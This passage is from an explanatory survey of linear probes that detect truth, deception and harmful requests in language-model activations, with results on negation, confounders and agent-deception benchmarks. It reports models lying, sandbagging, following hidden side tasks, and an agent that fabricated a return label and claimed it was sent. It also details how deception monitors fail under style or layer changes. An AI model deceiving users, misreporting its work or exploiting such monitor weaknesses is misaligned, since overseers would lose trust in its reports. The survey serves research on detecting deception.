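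The method's accuracy should also be compared with that of random linear probes, which Fabien Roger found in 2023 average 75% on some of the easy datasets. This is probably because the two texts in a pair differ in little besides which one is right, so an arbitrary direction picks up part of that difference. After correction for chance, an accuracy of 90% gives a score of 0.80 with a baseline of 50%, but only 0.60 with a baseline of 75%. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* notes that Roger also built several different probes with both low loss and high accuracy, so a low loss does not identify a unique direction.

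### Why "not" can invert a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers fail on statements containing the word "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) offer an explanation that also applies to linear probes. A model may represent how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France, as well as whether a statement is true. These two features match in affirmative statements, but adding "not" reverses whether the statement is true without changing how closely the two things are associated.

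A small model with two coordinates shows what follows. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they do not. Suppose the activation is

h = (T·t, A·a)

where T and A are the strengths with which a layer encodes truth and association. In affirmative training statements a always equals t, so the difference of class means is w = (2T, 2A), and the probe's score is

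s = 2T²t + 2A²a

With "not" in the sentence a equals −t, and the score becomes 2(T² − A²)t. Its sign depends on which feature is stronger.

| Statement | t | a | Score if T = 1, A = 2 | Score if T = 2, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +10 | +10 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | +6 | −6 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −6 | +6 |

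Both probes classify every affirmative statement correctly. On negated statements, the probe is always right when truth is stronger than association, and always wrong, with an AUROC of 0, when association is stronger.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences about the locations of cities, then tested it on negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probe was almost perfect on affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe scored every false sentence as more likely to be true than every true one. Reversing its sign would therefore make it perfect, but one needs labels from the new data to know that the sign is wrong.

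Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that reverses with "not" and how much lies along one that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 0.38 of the variation and the stable one for about 0.1. Each accounts for about 0.33 at layer 12, and the stable direction accounts for more in later layers. Marks and Tegmark had observed a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, using statements about cities. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false statements for affirmative sentences is opposite to the one for negated sentences. The two directions are roughly perpendicular somewhat later, and they align in still later layers.

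The simplest remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated sentences. In the two-coordinate model, half of the true statements then have association +1 and half have −1, so the association cancels and w becomes (2T, 0). Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city sentences to the training data improved transfer, mainly to negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) instead models the two directions explicitly. Its method, as described in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), first finds a truth direction by least-squares regression on the truth labels, then a second direction by logistic regression on whether each statement contains a negation. It projects every activation onto both directions and fits a final classifier to the resulting two numbers. Poulis and colleagues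 suspect that the two-dimensional result is partly due to the choice of layer. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the reversing and stable directions happen to be equally strong.

### The case for a shared truth direction

Marks and Tegmark give the best-known evidence that a single direction separates true from false statements across subjects. They used templates to build sets of short, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative sizes of numbers. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. This held for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B with every probing method they tried. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so the probes probably didn't rely on a cue specific to one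 subject. Because the templates make the sentences so regular, the results also need to be compared with the text baselines covered in a later section.

Probes transferred better in bigger models. In LLaMA-2-7B, statements about numbers cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separate along the same direction.

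Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", which would make the sentence false. The correlation between a sentence's log-probability and its truth is −0.63 across the negated city sentences, compared with +0.85 for the affirmative ones. Marks and Tegmark trained another set of probes, on text unrelated to facts, to distinguish the most likely last word from the hundredth most likely. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth are negatively correlated, so plausibility alone cannot explain how the truth probes transfer.

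"The Geometry of Truth" tests whether a model uses a probe's direction when it labels statements as true or false. The prompt contains a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled statement about a Spanish word. The experiment adds the probe's direction to the activations over the end of that last statement and measures the change in the model's answer. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, computed from affirmative and negated sentences about cities, scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well.

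One result in the same experiment casts doubt on the claim that the direction represents truth. The difference of means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, higher than logistic regression on real facts. Probability and truth correlate at 0.95 for these Spanish statements, so an intervention on plausibility could look much like an intervention on truth. Uncontroversial statements also cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, so a probe for popular opinion would have passed the same tests.

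The hyperplane study by Liu, Chen and colleagues used a much wider range of material. They collected 49 datasets in 17 kinds of task, trained probes on 41 of them, and tested on 8 datasets from three kinds of task that were not in the training data: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the average accuracies on the new tasks were:

| Method | Accuracy on new tasks |
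|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's text | 60.9% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is right | 64.8% |
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model as a classifier | 77.7% |

Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so variety mattered more than the number of examples. The difference-of-means probe was more accurate in other models, reaching 73.9% in LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and 77.1% in Mistral-7B. These results are reasonable evidence that some information about truth is shared across tasks. But 70% is well below the scores on familiar data, and asking the 13B model the question directly does nearly as well as the probe, at 72.7%.

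### The case for local and fragile ones

In the same study, however, the logistic regression probe that scored 82.3% on TruthfulQA averaged only 54.4% on the eight other datasets, and the difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. A logistic regression probe trained on other tasks scored 64.0% on XSum, a set of news summaries, but adding XSum's own training examples raised its accuracy to 90.2%. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the text-generation datasets, so a probe might learn some feature other than falsehood that GPT-4's false summaries share.

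A probe can fail to transfer because it learned the wrong cue or because the model's internal representations separate true from false statements less well in the new text. Haller and colleagues tried to isolate the second cause by training and testing their probes on the same altered text. They added typos, rearranged clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the altered text was for the model by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. Across ten models and four datasets, true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose.

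This is stronger evidence of fragility than an ordinary transfer test, because the probe was retrained on the altered sentences. But it concerns the model at least as much as the probe. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted to judge the statements itself, its results fell faster than the probes' scores. The effect also appeared on a set of exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so it was not limited to facts the model lacked.

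Probes can also do worse on statements that take more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps while keeping the subject fixed. A probe trained on simple city sentences did well on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but much worse on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on five-city lists like this one reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contain some information about the answer. A probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists, possibly because the model can check two cities one at a time without counting. Harder sentences are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of difficulty and length.

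Some of their results do not favour local directions, though. A probe trained on single-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the simplest city tasks at layer 25. When the prompt asked the model to evaluate each statement, the average rose to 1.0. But the directions found for simple facts with this request were almost perpendicular to those found without it, and probes trained without the request lost accuracy sharply at some layers when tested with it.

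### A spectrum of directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right. On their account, a model has some directions that mark truth in every domain, some that work in a few related domains and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these directions because the training data doesn't distinguish them. It transfers well if the general directions dominate in the new domain, and badly if the domain-specific ones do. The Paris example is the extreme case, in which the domain-specific part reverses.

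Ying and colleagues tested linear probes for truthfulness, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC in its own domain. Probes trained on any of these five domains transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two datasets of lies that depend on what the user believes or expects. However, a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so poor transfer between two domains doesn't show that no common direction exists.

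The general directions were separated from the local ones by first training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, training another, and so on. The first probe was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After the shared directions were removed, new probes could still work in a single domain, but they were close to chance in the others.

A direction that works in every training domain may not represent a single notion of truth. If a model encoded the truth of empirical facts along one axis and the truth of logical claims along an unrelated one, the sum of the two axes would classify both kinds of statement correctly, provided each kind varied only along its own axis. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because their general direction steered the model poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, most domain-specific directions slightly widened the gap in log-probability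 between right and wrong answers to factual questions, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Testing on domains left out of training, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did, is a better check on whether a direction shared across domains extends to new material.

The other main result is a way to measure how similar two probes are. The ordinary measure is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which treats every direction in activation space as equally important. In Ying and colleagues' data, though, nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes may differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without ever disagreeing about an actual statement. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

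cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

For example, the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, which suggests that they are almost opposite. If the test data has a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995, because the probes differ only in the second coordinate, which hardly varies.

Ying and colleagues used this measure to compare a probe from one domain with a probe trained on the test domain. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. This result weakens arguments for separate notions of truth that rely only on perpendicular weight vectors, including the part of Poulis and colleagues' case that relies on angles. It does not affect their transfer tests.

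The near-perfect fit is partly expected, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another whose scores closely follow it must also do well. The measure also has limited use for predicting how well a probe will do in a new domain, because training the comparison probe requires labelled examples from that domain, which could be used to test the first probe directly.

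### When the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong

Li and colleagues found that probe accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 40 points higher than the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's own generated answers. They took this as a sign that the model contains information about what is true that its answers don't reflect. But the two figures measure different tasks, since the probe labels supplied answers as true or false, while the model has to generate true answers.

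Liu, Casper and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the probe judge the same answers that they asked the model about directly. The probes were more accurate in every case, but the gap varied widely. For GPT-J it was 0.7 percentage points on BoolQ, 4.5 on SciQ and 20.6 on CREAK, where the model's own answers were at chance.

"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) attributes much of the probes' lead over direct queries to better calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated predictor is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the queries were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Suppose the two disagree on 100 yes–no questions, with the query confident every time and the probe only 55% sure. If the probe is calibrated, it will be right on about 55 of them and the query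 on about 45. The probe is more accurate even though it was unsure of every answer, so its lead is not evidence that the model internally represents the correct answer but states a different one.

The cases most relevant to that interpretation are those in which the probe is confidently right and the query is confidently wrong. These were common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

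The probe also has a training advantage because it learns from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. After Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its own answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Probes and queries also succeed on partly different questions. For GPT-J on SciQ, the probe was 88.6% accurate and the query 84.1%, while a weighted average of their predictions was 90.5% accurate.

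## Lies and deception

A deception probe has to detect whether a model is asserting something it does not hold to be true, regardless of whether the statement is actually false. Suppose a model holds that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Answering "Sydney" would be false but honest, while answering "Canberra" to mislead the user would be a lie even though the answer is true. The best-known scores come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose probe separated deceptive from honest replies with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Several studies from 2026 find that similar probes can fall to chance or below when the cues that usually accompany lying change.

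### Why the labels are hard to obtain

Anyone can look up the capital of Australia, but researchers have to infer what a model holds true. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation itself establishes the fact, for example because a tool has just returned it.
- The model gives one answer under pressure and the opposite answer when the experimenters remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
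- Someone trained the model on texts that it could predict well only by absorbing the fact.

Labels based on the conversation take little effort to create, and researchers can reuse them for any competent model. The other labels usually require separate work on each model.

Intent is even harder to establish, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues dropped one test for this reason. In that test, an AI assistant at a simulated company had mass-produced positive comments about a colleague's research, and an auditor asked whether it had done anything suspicious or unethical. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct mentioned the comments only about half the time. The probe's AUROC was 0.872 when the other replies were counted as deceptive. But the model's hidden reasoning contained no sign of concealment, and the model seems not to have recognised the task as questionable. A low score could therefore mean either that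 the probe was bad or that there was no deception.

Whether a false statement made in role-play is a lie depends on whether it is judged against the model's beliefs or the character's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's default belief, which is what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat. The paper gives a safety reason for this choice, which is that the user sees the same falsehood whether the model is lying or playing a role. But one could reasonably call the statement acting, and then a probe that didn't flag it as a lie would be correct.

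Many training sets avoid these difficulties by instructing the model to be honest in some examples and to lie in others, but each label then records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied.

### The 2025 result on Llama-3.3-70B

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on two datasets. One reuses Zou and colleagues' honesty contrast. Its replies are true facts with the last five tokens removed, so it contains no lies. The other consists of the model's own replies in role-play scenarios where a character has a reason to lie, such as a student explaining why an assignment is late. GPT-4o graded these replies as honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

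The main probe is a logistic regression trained on the instructed pairs. It uses the residual stream after layer 22 of 80 and averages its scores over all the tokens in a reply. The tests use replies that Llama wrote itself. In the insider-trading scenario, the model acts as an automated trader, receives a tip about a merger, and sometimes trades on it. It then has to report to its manager, and if it hides the tip, the manager asks about it directly. In the sandbagging test, the system prompt tells the model to give wrong answers to questions about potentially dangerous science and to answer other questions normally.

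| Test | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | AUROC | AUROC with ambiguous replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 84 | 203 | 0.964 | 0.913 |
| Insider trading, report | 669 | 336 | 0.999 | 0.978 |
| Insider trading, direct question | 24 | 630 | 0.974 | – |
| Sandbagging | 511 | 420 | 0.983 | 0.982 |

This is impressive transfer from a training set of unfinished factual statements on topics such as whales. The main scores exclude ambiguous replies, many of which are partial truths or evasions. The last column gives the scores when those replies are counted as honest or as deceptive. The score for the direct question depends on only 24 honest replies.

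For a more practical measure of detection, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also ran the probe on nearly 10,000 replies to requests from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of those replies. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

This figure is partly due to using ordinary chat as the comparison. Many honest replies in the test scenarios also scored above the threshold, probably because the probe responds both to lies and to situations where lying would be useful. On another set of role-play prompts, honest replies scored higher when the character had a reason to lie than when it did not. One false positive came from an employee who admitted exaggerating their role in a project. A 1% false-positive rate on Alpaca is therefore a poor guide to the rate on negotiations, confessions or customer complaints.

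The threshold is also sensitive to the layer used. With a probe two layers later in the model, the detection rate on both insider-trading tests fell to nearly 0, although the probe still ranked deceptive replies above honest ones reasonably well.

The probe trained on role-play separated held-out role-play replies perfectly and did slightly better on the trading reports. It did significantly worse on sandbagging, and much worse at separating deceptive replies from ordinary chat. Both classes in its training data came from situations that reward lying, so detecting such situations would not have helped separate the classes during training.

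Another variant added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" after each reply, and read the activation there. It detected more than 99% of deceptive replies in all four tests at a 1% false-positive rate on Alpaca. However, it scored every reply in the sandbagging test as highly deceptive, including the honest ones. A probe can therefore distinguish deceptive replies from ordinary chat almost perfectly and still be unable to tell lies from honest answers within a scenario.

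GPT-4o did about as well as the main probe by reading the transcripts. The lies in these tests are fairly blatant, so the results do not show that activations can reveal deception a reader would miss.

### Training prompts and changes of style

The wording of the instructed pair can strongly affect a probe's accuracy. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, while varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%.

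These percentages concern the prompts used to train the probe, not the monitored model's system prompt. They also depend on how widely each factor varied. The prompts covered many kinds of deception and ways of describing it, but the Gemma probes used only three layers.

With the default prompts, AUROC on ten deception datasets ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. The lowest score was on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give when asked neutrally. Probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations can contain a usable signal even when the default prompts give a low score.

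Natarajan and colleagues argue for matching the probe to the type of deception one wants to detect. Using the best prompt pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they chose those pairs using the test results. A single pair chosen on validation data reached 0.721. In a fairer test, they generated data for 16 known types of deception. The matching probe beat the default one on 12 of them but ranked among the three best probes on only 8, so matching helps but doesn't reliably select one of the best probes.

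They interpret the importance of the prompts as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) suggests that the probes may simply detect the instruction to lie. In the study, Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters answered 1,000 factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts. The best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model apparently answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, and the probes scored these examples as highly as actual lies.

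A detector that responded only to actual lies could not have achieved this. If a share q of the examples labelled deceptive were really lies, and the detector gave every other example the same low score, its AUROC would be

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

For q between 0.59 and 0.71, a pure lie detector would have an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86 on this data, so 0.998 is too high. The probe must be detecting the instruction, or perhaps the model's intention to follow it, even when the model failed to do so.

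Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the 27B probe's AUROC to 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the fragility.

However, most of this recovery came from probing a different layer of the 27B model. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, the probe trained without any added styles already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. The extra training data therefore improved the average by only about 0.06. Both layers gave near-perfect scores on clean data, so testing on clean data would not have revealed which one was more robust.

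Performance also fell when the kind of deception changed. For the 27B model, a probe trained on instructed answers scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on MASK. Kumar takes such results as evidence against a single direction for deception. Kumar also points to the poor performance of a probe limited to the first principal component, but this argument is weaker because that component need not be the best direction for detecting deception. The full logistic regression also uses a single direction, and it scores almost perfectly on the original data.

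### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

These probes may detect something other than lies. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas whose views contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They scored each earlier probe on how well it ranked true answers above false ones.

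In the original replies, the system prompt gives away the label, since every false answer comes from a persona. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The true answer is then less likely and goes against the instruction to play the persona, so a probe that relies on either cue will rank the answers the wrong way round. They also built a separate test for each of three possible confounders:

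- For likelihood, the prompt contains examples that reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- For persona belief, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the model has to put its answer to "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule, as in "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, as in "[11]".

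These are the AUROCs for a selection of probes on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructed pairs, PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play lies | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
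| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top row shows a reconstruction of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main probe. Its AUROC drops from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers follow the same persona prompt, so the difference between the prompts apparently accounted for much of its original score.

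Every earlier probe in the table scores below chance on compliance. This shows that they respond more strongly to a broken instruction than to a wrong sum when the two conflict. They may still respond to falsehood when there is no such conflict.

The bottom row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data includes yes–no questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so truth no longer correlates with likelihood or compliance. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove those confounders. Its 0.976 on the persona data is better evidence, because the probe was not trained on that data. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

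### Perfect aliasing

A probe can learn the wrong property even when its training data contains no unusual cues. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully if an ally asks for it and report the opposite if a rival does.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the prescribed answer is 1 minus the true bit, which gives

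AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

If the probe has learned the prescribed answer, it will score near 0 as a truth detector on conversations with rivals, even if the model still represents the truth. Truth probes fail on negation in the same way, except that they have learned association instead of the prescribed answer.

In a Gemma 2 9B model trained by reward to play the game, the probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. Readers could easily have misread the near-zero score as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth.

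Perfect accuracy on compliant examples does not show which property a probe has learned. Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals, and compared a probe retrained for each instruction with one trained only once. For one instruction, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out allies, but on rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Someone who retrained the probe for every condition could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

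Aliasing does not always invert a probe. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the low scores in other studies, such as the 0.374 on MASK.

Training on both kinds of conversation used about twice as many examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. The probe could also be reading a stored copy of the prompt, because the prompt states the bit. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But the model in that version lied to rivals only some of the time. For a monitor, the bigger problem is that this training needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which may not exist until someone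 has caught it doing so.

### Lies by agents

Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, provide more realistic examples of deception because researchers can compare what an agent reports with what it did. *AgentDecept* (2026), by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, tests nine models on simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox, under pressures like conflicting orders and broken tools. One agent could not forward a return label because the file was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the same name and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

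Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to detect falsification, meaning explicit claims that the execution record contradicts. On 37 Gemini runs with falsification and 295 without, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. The detection rates look much less impressive:

| False-positive rate per neutral turn | Runs with falsification detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
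| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would imply a detection rate of about 71% at 1% false positives. The actual rate is far lower, probably in part because a few neutral turns score very high. The detection rates are also imprecise because there are only 37 positive runs. Their 95% intervals are roughly 10% to 34% at the strictest threshold and 41% to 71% at the next.

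The false-positive rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. The runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one in

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of honest runs of that length. At 5%, where the probe catches everything, the figure would be about 56%. Deception is also likely to be rarer in ordinary use than in this test set, which would make an even larger share of the alarms false.

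Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Gemini, which wrote the misleading reports, through the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. Their probe can therefore detect signs of deception in the transcript, but not anything that Gemini represented internally and left out of its output.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do probe the acting model, and their results are much more favourable. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on whether the final reply is false. The set includes every combination of an honest or deceptive earlier answer and a final "Yes" or "No". Neither predicts the label by itself, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting only an earlier lie or only the word "No". This prevents some of the shortcuts available in instructed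 pairs.

The probes were tested on agents with an ordinary main task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to do something the user had not asked for. After each tool call, the agent was asked about its actions, and the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" were compared. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of such tasks. The best language models that monitored only the agent's visible actions reached 0.977 and 0.976 but used far more computing power.

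The negative examples include steps from before the agent began the hidden task. The hidden instruction was already present at those steps, so a probe could not get a near-perfect score just by detecting it. The probes still had an advantage over the text monitors, because the agent's activations can carry information from the system prompt, which the monitors could not see. On the long BashArena runs, general follow-up questions caused false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task.

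The results on models trained to have hidden goals are harder to explain by cues in the text, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. Probes trained mainly on lies that contradict the conversation distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting. The new probes also detected lies by well-known open-weight models about politically sensitive topics.

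These scores show how well a good detector can use activations, but a linear probe might do worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four designs, from an average of linear probes at several layers to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, and found that more data and more capacity both helped. The training data is also still largely artificial. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning. Other models wrote nearly all of the transcripts, so the probes had few or no examples of the monitored model's own lies to learn from.

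## Harmful requests and refusals

A score for a "refusal probe" can refer to any of three targets: whether a request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or whether a direction in activation space causes refusals. Most of the high scores are for detecting harmful requests, including Zou and colleagues' "over 90%" for harmful instructions. On clean benchmarks, linear probes rank harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.98, but a probe can get a similar score by detecting differences in style between datasets instead of harm. Probes trained on whether the model actually refused are much rarer, and one of the larger ones was 89% accurate. The best-known result about refusal comes from an intervention, so it has no probe accuracy.

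Harmfulness and refusal are correlated but far from identical. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used a language model and human reviewers to label the responses of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts. The model failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. It refused 32.0% of all prompts, which implies that about half were harmful. A perfect detector of harmful prompts would therefore predict this model's refusals with an accuracy of about 81% and an AUROC of about 0.85.

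### Probes for harmful requests

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested linear probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. There were three models from each of four families: a base model, which has only learned to predict text; a chat model trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones; and a version of the chat model that no longer refuses. Llorente-Saguer trained the probes on 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, and chose which layer to probe using a separate validation set of 100 prompts.

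The best method had an average AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The difference-of-class-means method detected only 70.6%, although its AUROC was nearly as high, at 0.975.

Three of the test sources played no part in training. HarmBench and JailbreakBench supplied harmful prompts, and XSTest supplied harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The AUROCs of the best method, averaged over the 12 models, were:

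| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (used in training) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The probes transferred well. XSTest was easier than Alpaca for all three harmful sources, which suggests that the probes did not rely only on alarming words, since that would have made XSTest harder. But XSTest may have been easier because its prompts also differ in form from the harmful ones. A stricter test would pair each borderline prompt with a harmful one written in the same way.

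The probes did about as well on the models that no longer refuse as on the ordinary chat models, with AUROCs within 0.003 of each other. High accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence of whether the model will refuse them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their chat versions. Its probes already detected harmfulness in the base models, and the later training did not systematically improve the scores.

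Activations may not be necessary for detecting harmful prompts. Two safety classifiers that use only the text did better than Llorente-Saguer's probes on the same test set. At a 1% false-positive rate, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 99.6%. These classifiers have 8 and 7 billion parameters, many times more than the small models in the main test, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using activations. A third text classifier, ShieldGemma, caught only 30.4% despite an AUROC of 0.939.

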